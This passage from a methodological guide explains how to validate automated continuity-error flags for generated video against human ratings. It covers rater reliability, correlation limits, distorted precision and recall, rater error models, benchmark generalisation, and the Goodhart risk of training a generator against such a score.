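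Even if MotionInsight clearly beat the volunteer, that would be little evidence of how it compares with people in general. The test set is large enough to measure this volunteer's correlation quite precisely, but another volunteer might do much better or worse. The comparison also favours the software, because MotionInsight learned from videos that the annotators had scored by the same conventions, whereas the volunteer had to guess what separates a 3 from a 4.

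The result shows that MotionInsight reproduces these annotators' scores about as well as one new volunteer does, and far better than the general-purpose VLMs in the study. GPT-5.4, for example, had a Spearman correlation of 0.370 for object consistency. The result doesn't show that MotionInsight could replace the volunteer, since the two may fail on different videos. The volunteer could have noticed every vanished object and still lost points for judging small wobbles too harshly.

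A stronger test would compare MotionInsight with a trained annotator. Researchers could leave out one annotator at a time and measure how closely that annotator's scores and the software's each match the average of the other two annotators' scores.

### TRAJAN: a spread of about half

Pairs of raters had too few videos in common for Allen and colleagues to compare people directly, so they calculated the standard deviation of the three answers for each video and averaged it over all videos. Each rater's answers were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across the whole dataset. The average standard deviation between raters was 0.46 to 0.53, depending on the question, so people differed about half as much over one video as a single person's answers varied across all of them.

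The average spread of 0.49 makes the raters' agreement look better than it is. Three people answering at random would have an average spread below 1, because three answers rarely cover the full range. If the answers followed a bell curve, that average would be about 0.72 or 0.89, depending on which standard formula the researchers used. Compared with those figures, 0.49 shows real agreement, but with a lot of noise.

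The spread was somewhat smaller for videos with medium or high camera motion. For EvalCrafter, it fell from 0.46–0.49 to 0.41–0.43 on the questions about consistency and realism.

Allen and colleagues repeated the EvalCrafter study with five raters per question and a five-point scale in place of the slider, and reported a spread of only 0.07 to 0.12. On the same scale as the other figures, that would mean the raters were almost unanimous, which is hard to believe for questions like these. The paper describes the same processing for both studies, but these figures look more like fractions of the slider's length, so they are weak evidence that a five-point scale removes disagreement.

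The paper concludes that people care about different aspects of a video even when they answer a basic question about consistency. It advises caution about using human judgments as a gold standard for choosing between models. For a continuity flag, this is a reason to ask raters about one object, such as a cup, and one event, since each rater may otherwise decide differently what counts as "consistency".

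### The limit on correlations

Random errors in the labels lower the correlation that any score can reach. Reliability is the share of the variation in the labels that comes from real differences between clips. If the reliability is $R$, a score that measured those differences perfectly would have this correlation with the labels:

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{R}$$

Averaging several raters increases the reliability. If one rater's reliability is $R_1$, the average of $k$ raters has:

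$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

VidMotion's alphas can serve as rough estimates of a single annotator's reliability, $R_1$. The last column of the next table gives $\sqrt{R_1R_3}$, where $R_3$ is the reliability of the three annotators' average, as an estimate of how well another trained annotator would match that average.

| What they judged | One annotator | Average of three | Highest correlation for a perfect score | Expected for another trained annotator |
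|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Motion continuity | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

For object consistency, the volunteer's Pearson correlation of 0.774 is well below the 0.86 expected of a trained annotator. The gap is similar for motion continuity but almost disappears for physical plausibility. Matching an untrained person is therefore a weak test for object consistency, the dimension closest to a continuity flag. MotionInsight's 0.750 is also far below the limit of 0.96, so label noise explains only a small part of its errors.

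TRAJAN's correlation of 0.29 for consistency of motion is also too low to be explained by rater disagreement alone. A spread of 0.49 among raters corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.54 to 0.69 for one rater, and averaging three raters would then allow a correlation of about 0.88 to 0.93. For disagreement alone to lower the correlation to 0.29, the labels' reliability would have to be only 0.08.

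The formula assumes that raters' errors are random and unrelated to one another, to the true quality of the clips and to the software's mistakes. It is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for Spearman's. VidMotion's alphas may also differ on the test set, whose videos come from more generators than the rest.

Shared mistakes are the most serious exception. If all three raters overlook a vanished cup, their agreement raises the reliability, and the formula gives a higher limit. That limit describes how well software can predict the raters' answers, even if those answers are wrong.

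### The limit on precision and recall

Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are faulty. The raters' labels catch 80 of these and wrongly mark 3 percent of the good clips, which is 27 out of 900. A perfect flag marks exactly the 100 faulty clips. Measured against the 107 labelled ones, it scores:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{80}{100}=80\%, \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{80}{107}\approx 75\%$$

All of the apparent flagging mistakes are rater errors. The 20 "false alarms" are real errors that the raters missed, and the 27 "missed errors" are good clips that they wrongly marked as having errors.

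Measured recall suffers most when errors are rare. With 20 faulty clips in 1,000, the same labelling would catch 16 of them and wrongly mark about 29 good clips, or 3 percent of the good ones. The perfect flag's measured precision would still be 80 percent, but its measured recall would fall to 35 percent. Even this low rate of rater error can therefore make recall estimates on everyday video far too low.

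A worse flag can even score higher than the perfect one. If the 20 faults that raters missed were all half-second blinks, a flag that also missed them would mark only the other 80 clips. Its measured precision would be 100 percent, and its recall would match the perfect flag's 75 percent. A developer using these labels to choose between the two flags would pick the one that misses brief errors.

An ordinary flag's score is lowered by both its own mistakes and the raters' mistakes. Suppose a flag, like the raters, catches 80 percent of the faulty clips and marks 3 percent of the good ones, and its errors are independent of theirs. Its true precision is 75 percent and its true recall is 80 percent, but measured against the raters' labels, both are about 61 percent.

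A second rater with the same error rates would also score 61 percent against the first. Scoring a second rater the same way as the software therefore gives a useful comparison. *Spotlight* scored new annotators this way, and their low scores made the VLMs' results easier to interpret. If a flag and a second rater both score about 61 percent, these labels can't show which is more accurate.

Gold-standard trials can supply the raters' error rates, with planted errors showing how often people catch a fault and real clips how often they report one that isn't there. With those two rates, it is possible to correct the base rate. In the example, raters marked 10.7 percent of all clips, so the true share of faulty clips is:

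$$\frac{0.107-0.03}{0.80-0.03}=10\%$$

Correcting the base rate using raters' sensitivity to planted errors works only if those errors are about as hard to see as the generator's own. If they are easier to see, the raters will seem more sensitive than they are, and the corrected base rate will be too low.

### More raters

Adding raters is the simplest way to reduce random mistakes, but the result depends on how many must agree. The table uses the same 1,000 clips and assumes that each rater catches 80 percent of faults, wrongly marks 3 percent of good clips and makes mistakes independently of the others.

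| Rule | Faults labelled, out of 100 | Good clips wrongly marked, out of 900 | Perfect flag's precision | Perfect flag's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80 | 27 | 80% | 75% |
| Any one of three | 99 | 79 | 99% | 56% |
| At least two of three | 90 | 2 | 90% | 97% |
| All three | 51 | 0 | 51% | 100% |

A majority of three works well here because one person's slip rarely changes the result. With five raters, a majority would catch 94 faults.

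Adding raters doesn't help when most people miss the same error. For the change of actor that only 33 percent of viewers noticed, going from three raters to five would lower the chance of a majority reporting it from 26 to 21 percent. Asking the raters directly about the actor will help more than adding two more. If the aim is to learn what audiences notice, though, raters should not be prompted, because the low detection rate is the result being measured.

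### Adjudication and soft labels

In adjudication, someone reviews the clips that raters disagree on and decides the final label. *HuM-Eval* (Zhang, Guan and Song, 2026) used this approach in studying how well generated videos show human bodies and movement. When annotators' ratings of a video varied widely, two more experts adjusted the scores.

Adjudication costs less than adding raters to every clip, and it can correct slips and misreadings, but it doesn't catch mistakes that all the raters make. If three raters each have a 33 percent chance of noticing an error independently, all three will miss it 30 percent of the time, and the clip won't go to the experts because the raters agree. Reviewing a random sample of unanimous clips would show how often this happens.

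The person who settles a disagreement between raters should not be one of them and should not have seen the software's flag. Abbas and colleagues used two vision-language models as annotators and had one of them choose between the answers when the two disagreed. They point out that this step can't count as independent validation.

On an ambiguous clip, an expert's decision may only replace three opinions with one. Soft labels record the split instead. If two of three raters say a cup vanished, the label is 0.67. Suppose the software flags four clips, which three, two, two and one of the three raters called faulty. By majority vote, precision is 75 percent. With soft labels, it is 8 of 12 votes, or 67 percent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rater agrees with a randomly chosen flag.

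A soft label of 0.67, meaning that two of three raters saw an error, is sensible for a team that wants to know how viewers will react. It is less useful for debugging a tracker, because it could mean that the clip is ambiguous or that one rater looked away. Soft labels also make 100 percent precision impossible unless raters unanimously answered "yes" for every flagged clip, so a flag's score needs to be compared with the score a second group of raters would get.

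### Models of rater error

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, where clinicians can record different answers for the same patient.

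The calculation starts with a guess at each clip's label, such as the majority vote. Treating these guesses as correct, it estimates how often each rater catches an error and how often each reports one that isn't there. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each clip is faulty, which gives better guesses. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method has worked out that 10 percent of clips are faulty. Rater A catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly marks 1 percent of good clips. Raters B and C each catch only 50 percent and wrongly mark 5 percent. On one clip, A reports an error and the other two don't. The odds that the clip is faulty are:

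$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.90}{0.01}\times\frac{0.50}{0.95}\times\frac{0.50}{0.95}\approx 2.8$$

The probability that the error is real is about 73 percent, even though most raters said "no". Rater A's report is strong evidence of an error because A almost never raises a false alarm, while the lack of a report from B and C is weak evidence against one because they miss half of all errors.

The basic method for estimating rater reliability assumes that raters make mistakes independently and that each has the same error rates on every clip. Continuity errors make both assumptions less plausible, since everyone finds a cup that disappears and reappears easier to spot in an empty room than in a crowd. If two raters agree because both always watch faces, the method may rate them as reliable and a third, who keeps reporting vanished cups, as unreliable.

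Estimating a rater's errors also requires enough data on that rater. If one clip in fifty is faulty, a rater who labels 200 clips sees about four faulty ones, which is far too few to estimate how often they catch faults. VidMotion would be better suited, because its 21 annotators scored an average of nearly 1,000 videos each. GeneVA has only one annotator per video, so there is no overlap from which to estimate anyone's errors.

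The method treats every disagreement as a rater's mistake. Unless "error" is defined first, a rater who thinks it reasonable that the woman put the cup down will seem to miss errors.

### What discarding raters does to agreement

Removing raters who click without watching is necessary, but the rule for removing them matters. HuM-Eval began with ten professional annotators, but Zhang and colleagues measured how consistent the annotators' ratings were with one another and averaged only the scores of the seven most consistent.

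Suppose ten people watch the cup clip, and three notice that the cup has vanished. Of the 45 pairs of raters, 24 agree, or 53 percent. If the researchers drop the three who correctly noticed the error because they disagree with the majority, agreement rises to 100 percent, but the share who noticed the error falls from 30 percent to zero. Selecting raters by their agreement across many clips would have a less extreme effect, but it would still favour raters who share the majority's habits.

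Selecting annotators who agree with each other can also make an automated score look better, because their average rating is less noisy and so easier to predict. HuM-Eval's scores had Spearman correlations of 0.593 and 0.572 with the seven annotators' average ratings of bodies and movement. The correlations might be lower with the average ratings of ten unselected viewers.

PersistBench (He et al.) excluded raters for failing a trial with a known answer or for contradicting themselves, not for disagreeing with other raters. The known-answer trial is the safer check, provided the answer is obvious to anyone paying attention.

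The repeated trial is stricter than it looks, because reversing any one of its three answers excluded the whole questionnaire. If careful raters have a 7 percent chance of reversing each answer, about one in five will fail. On a close pair, where the chance might be 20 percent, nearly half will fail. Those raters may have been attentive but found the two videos hard to tell apart.

Only 55 percent of the planned comparisons remained, although some of the others may never have been completed. The correlations also leave out "not sure" answers, so they include only people who judged the repeated trial consistently, and only videos on which they had an opinion. These exclusions are reasonable for testing whether a score measures permanence, but they probably overstate how well ordinary viewers would agree with one another or with the software.

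Researchers can limit this problem by setting the rule for excluding raters before they collect answers and basing it on trials with known answers. They should report how many raters they excluded for each reason, and give rater agreement, precision and recall with and without those raters, because a flag that performs well only after the exclusions may not match what an audience sees.

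## Testing whether a flag still works on other videos

Precision and recall describe how a flag performed on the clips that raters saw. A new generator may make errors that the rule doesn't cover, and a tracker that worked on an empty scene may make mistakes on a crowded one. Anyone who wants to use a flag or a published score on different videos has to test how well the old result applies to them.

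### VMBench in other people's tests

VMBench (Ling et al., 2025) scores the motion in generated videos. Zhan and colleagues say it checks whether motion is consistent by filtering tracks with fixed rules. A setting that works for one set of videos may not work for the next, such as the width of the strip along the frame's edge where a track can end without being flagged.

Two teams have since compared VMBench's scores with new human ratings. For HuM-Eval, Zhang and colleagues used eight systems to generate videos of people from 100 prompts, and annotators rated each video for correct anatomy and smooth motion. The table gives the Spearman correlations across individual videos.

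| VMBench score | Rated anatomy | Rated smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal coherence | 0.292 | 0.280 |
| Object integrity | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Motion smoothness | 0.503 | 0.495 |

The temporal coherence figures are little evidence about vanished objects, because nobody asked the annotators whether anything vanished. A clip in which a man's cup disappears can still get full marks for anatomy and smoothness. A twisted leg can also lower both ratings without breaking a track. The object integrity result is more worrying, since a score for whether things keep their shape should correlate at least somewhat with a rating of anatomy. The table may contain a copying error, though, because two unrelated scores from other benchmarks, for flicker and for human anatomy, have the same pair of correlations (0.054 and 0.080).

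VMBench's motion smoothness score did fairly well in HuM-Eval, but on VidMotion its correlation with rated motion continuity was only 0.036. The gap is too large to be due to chance. With 1,386 test videos, the 95 percent confidence interval for the VidMotion correlation is about −0.02 to 0.09. The interval for HuM-Eval is about 0.44 to 0.55 if annotators rated all 800 videos.

One likely reason is that the two sets of raters answered different questions. In VidMotion, continuity means that one named object moves smoothly, without jumps or jitter. In one of its clips, a field hockey ball flashes back to an earlier position after a player hits it. According to HuM-Eval, VMBench uses frame-to-frame changes in an aesthetic score as a sign of motion quality. If the smoothness score works that way, a small ball that jumps between two good-looking frames would hardly affect it.

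The HuM-Eval ratings also seem to reflect general quality more than motion. VMBench's smoothness score matches the anatomy ratings slightly better than it matches the smoothness ratings. A VLM asked only whether each video was "high-quality and usable" reached a correlation of 0.556 with rated smoothness, higher than any VMBench score did. Any measure of how good a video looks would therefore do well on these ratings.

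The choice of generators probably widened the gap. HuM-Eval's eight generators range from 0.06 to 0.89 on its own motion score, so much of a score's correlation there can come from the difference between good and bad generators. In VidMotion, by contrast, eight of the nine generators have average continuity ratings between 3.1 and 4.1 out of 5. Zhan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that fixed rules don't generalise across different kinds of motion.

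These explanations can all be true at once, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate them. Asking both questions about the same clips, then calculating the correlations within each generator, would help a lot. For continuity flags, it would be more useful to run the temporal coherence score on VidMotion and compare it with the ratings for object consistency. Zhan and colleagues compared only the smoothness score.

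### Videos in which little moves

The amount of motion in the videos can also make a flag look better or worse than it is. In *Memobench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test from 360 reference clips in which the camera turns away from an object and then turns back. Ten generators had to reproduce each clip from its first frame and a text prompt, and seven also received a control signal such as a camera path.

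To check whether the object came back, the software searches for it with SAM 3 in every frame after the expected return. The published formula multiplies the share of frames with a detection by the average confidence of those detections. The number of detections cancels out, which leaves:

$$S=\frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}p_i$$

Here $n_R$ is the number of frames after the expected return, $n_d$ is the number of those frames in which SAM 3 detects the object, and $p_i$ is its confidence in each detection.

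The video generator LTX-Video ranked third of the ten on this score, although it hardly moved the camera. The object never left the view, so SAM 3 could still find it at the point where it was supposed to have returned. The next table compares LTX-Video with HunyuanWorldPlay, which followed the camera path best. All the scores run from 0 to 100 except reappearance, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Score | LTX-Video | HunyuanWorldPlay |
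|---|---|---|
| Following the camera path | 17.1 | 69.9 |
| Consistent appearance of the object | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Reappearance of the object | 0.330 | 0.582 |
| VLM questions about memory | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| VLM questions about following the prompt | 41.0 | 61.6 |

LTX-Video scored best of the ten generators on consistent appearance and on the memory questions, but its camera-path and prompt scores show that the test never took place. No other scores show this, so replacing the tracker with a VLM didn't solve the problem.

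Chen and colleagues checked the VLM against 30 people, who answered a sample of 96 questions. The majority answer matched the VLM's 92.9 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. But the questions were about the reference clips, in which the camera really turns and the object comes back. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the questions are clear, and weaker evidence about the VLM's accuracy on generated videos, where objects can melt and the camera may not move.

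Motion can distort precision and recall in the same way. In this invented example, half of 1,000 clips are nearly still, and the flag cannot detect errors but fires more often when things move.

| Clips | Faulty | Flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nearly still | 20 | 25 | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 500 with much motion | 100 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| All 1,000 | 120 | 225 | 41 | 18% | 12% |

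Among still clips and among moving clips, the flag does no better than marking clips at random. It seems to work only when the two groups are combined, where its precision is one and a half times the base rate. A validation on one mix of still and moving clips would therefore fail on another.

Allen and colleagues dealt with this problem in the older EvalCrafter ratings by grouping the videos according to optical flow, a measure of how far the picture shifts between frames. A flag based on point tracks can group videos by track length instead, because track length correlated with rated object speed (0.58 on EvalCrafter and 0.47 on VideoPhy).

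Grouping videos by motion doesn't remove everything their ratings have in common. TRAJAN never receives the prompt, but within the groups its score still correlated at 0.25 with ratings of how well the video fits the prompt, not far below its 0.33 for temporal consistency. Some of that agreement probably comes from a general impression of quality that raters carry over from one question to the next.

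### Replacing the tracker

A team may replace its tracker with a newer one without changing the rule. Besides trying SAM 3.1 in PersistBench, He and colleagues tested two other trackers and two other VLMs, replacing one component at a time. The table shows how closely each new permanence ranking matched the original, which used the large version of SAM 2.1 and a Qwen VLM.

| Replacement | Object outside the input view | Object in the input view |
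|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 Tiny, a smaller version of the same tracker | 0.993 | 0.944 |
| SAM 3.1, a newer tracker | 0.930 | 0.776 |
| XMem, an older tracker of a different design | 0.993 | 0.790 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as the VLM | 0.972 | 0.888 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as the VLM | 0.993 | 0.916 |

With 12 systems, a correlation of 0.993 means that two adjacent systems swapped places in the ranking. At 0.776, a system typically moved by about two places. With every replacement tracker, the order changed more where the object is in view and the scores are close together. The tracker's size mattered less than its design, since the small version of SAM 2.1 changed the order much less than SAM 3.1 or XMem did.

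None of these comparisons involved raters, so the table doesn't show which tracker is right. SAM 3.1 may lose fewer objects than SAM 2.1, or it may keep tracking a melted one for longer. A better tracker can lower a flag's recall if it keeps following a melted object that the old one dropped.

A ranking can also stay stable while the flags on individual clips change a lot, because mistakes on single clips average out. A test of a flag should therefore run both trackers on the same labelled clips.

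Testing a new tracker takes little extra labelling, because the reference labels describe the clips and not the software. In the worked example, raters labelled all 135 flagged clips and 200 of the 865 unflagged ones. Suppose a new tracker flags 140 clips, 90 of which already had a flag. About 12 of the other 50 will be in the labelled sample by chance, so the raters have only 38 more clips to watch. The one danger is reusing the labels too often. Someone who tries ten trackers on the same 50 faulty clips and keeps the best will be choosing partly on luck, and should confirm the result on clips set aside for that purpose.

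### Longer videos

Most of the evidence comes from short clips. PersistBench's videos last about ten seconds, and the object is typically outside the input view for only two and a half seconds. He and colleagues also tested one system, 4DGT, on ten videos of about a minute, but report only automated scores. The motion score fell from 61 to 45 percent when the object was outside the input view, and from 91 to 67 percent when it was in view.

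Some of that fall may come from tracking errors, since the tracker also has six times as long to make them. Running the real one-minute reference videos through the same software would show how much. The appearance score for objects outside the input view rose on the longer videos, but He and colleagues warn against treating this as an improvement. Only three of the ten videos had any frames in which the software could track the object there, so the score leaves out the seven worst cases.

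The longer videos also have coarser time resolution, because 4DGT produces 128 frames for each, or about one every half second. A cup that disappears for half a second would be missing from at most one frame, and a rule that requires 12 missing frames would flag only absences of more than five seconds. Limits should therefore be set in seconds.

The share of clean videos wrongly flagged also depends on their length. The flag in the worked example wrongly marks 10 percent of clean eight-second clips. If these false alarms occur at a steady rate, it will mark 55 percent of clean one-minute videos and 98 percent of clean five-minute ones. A flag on a whole five-minute video is then nearly useless, even though the software is no worse. The number of false alarms per minute (about 0.8 here) can be applied to videos of other lengths, provided the rate is steady.

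A flag that works on short videos may not work on longer ones. An object that returns after 40 seconds is harder to match than one that returns after two, and a reference picture from the first few frames becomes less useful as the light and camera angle change. Raters also have trouble with long gaps, since few people will remember whether a mug had a chip in it a minute ago. The side-by-side stills suggested for slow drift would help them too.

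### Training a generator against the flag

A developer can use a continuity score to train a generator as well as to check it. Zhan and colleagues did this with MotionInsight. For each prompt, a small version of the Wan 2.1 generator made eight videos, and a VLM listed the important moving objects in each. MotionInsight then gave every object its three scores out of 5, for consistency ($c$), continuity ($m$) and physical plausibility ($p$). The reward for the video is that of its worst object:

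$$R=\min_i\left(\frac{c_i}{5}\times\frac{m_i}{5}\times\frac{p_i}{5}\right)$$

If a woman gets 4 for everything, her reward is 0.51. If her cup gets 2 for consistency and 4 for the rest, the cup and the video both get a reward of 0.26. The training then made the generator more likely to produce videos like the best of the eight and less likely to produce ones like the worst.

Twenty volunteers compared pairs of videos and preferred the retrained generator's motion to the original's 93 percent of the time, and its overall quality 87 percent of the time. So training on an imperfect score can improve a generator, at least in one round with a choice of eight videos.

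Zhan and colleagues nevertheless warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. MotionInsight stays fixed while the generator changes, so the generator may learn to score higher without moving objects more realistically. For example, it could produce emptier scenes, because adding a moving object to a video can lower the reward but never raise it. It might also score well by moving objects less, because the instructions for MotionInsight state that a mostly static object is not necessarily poor.

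Reporting the amount of motion alongside the coherence score is a simple way to check whether a generator scored well by keeping things still. *MotionSpec* (2026) reports both for a generator trained with extra goals based on the paths that things follow. The generator scored 98.82 for temporal coherence on VMBench. Its score for visible motion was 23.74, compared with 22.91 for the same generator trained on the same data without those goals, so the gain in coherence didn't come from keeping things still. But a coherence score that close to 100 leaves little room to tell good generators apart, and human viewers are still needed to find the remaining errors.

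A flag can become much less useful even when training really does reduce the generator's errors. Suppose training removes 36 of the 40 faulty clips that the flag catches in the worked example, and none of the ten that it misses. The generator now produces only 14 faulty clips, but the flag catches just four of them, so recall falls from 80 to 29 percent. If the flag still raises false alarms on 10 percent of the clean clips, precision falls from 30 to 4 percent.

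If the training also raises the number of errors the flag can't detect from 10 to 30, the developer still sees correct flags drop by 90 percent, but the number of faulty clips drops by only about a third, from 50 to 34. The flag's output is the same whether or not these undetected errors increase, so the developer can only find out by having people check unflagged clips.

### When to validate again

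How much work a change calls for depends on whether it affects the software, the videos or the question.

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The threshold | Recount from the saved measurements and label any newly flagged clips |
| The tracker, the VLM or the embedding model | Set the threshold again on pilot clips, rerun the flag on the labelled clips and label any newly flagged ones |
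| The generator, including a new version of it | Label a new sample of flagged and unflagged clips |
| The kind of scene or the amount of motion | Run the flag on real footage of the same kind, then label a new sample |
| The length, frame rate or resolution | Convert limits from frames to seconds, then label a new sample |
| The generator has trained on the flag or a related score | Label a new sample with extra unflagged clips, ask about every kind of continuity error and measure the amount of motion |
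| The purpose, such as moving from debugging to predicting complaints | Keep the clips but have new raters answer the new question |

Some checks between validations need no raters. A team can regularly run the flag on a fixed set of real clips and on clips with planted errors. Any change in those results suggests that the software has changed. If those results stay the same but the share of new clips flagged changes, the videos have probably changed. They may contain more errors or just more crowds, so someone has to look at the clips.

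A modest sample is enough to estimate precision. If raters check 100 new flags and precision is still around 30 percent, the result will be accurate to within about nine percentage points, so a drop to 15 percent would be noticeable. Recall needs far more labels, as the worked example explains. A developer who can't collect that many after every update should at least do so when the generator changes.
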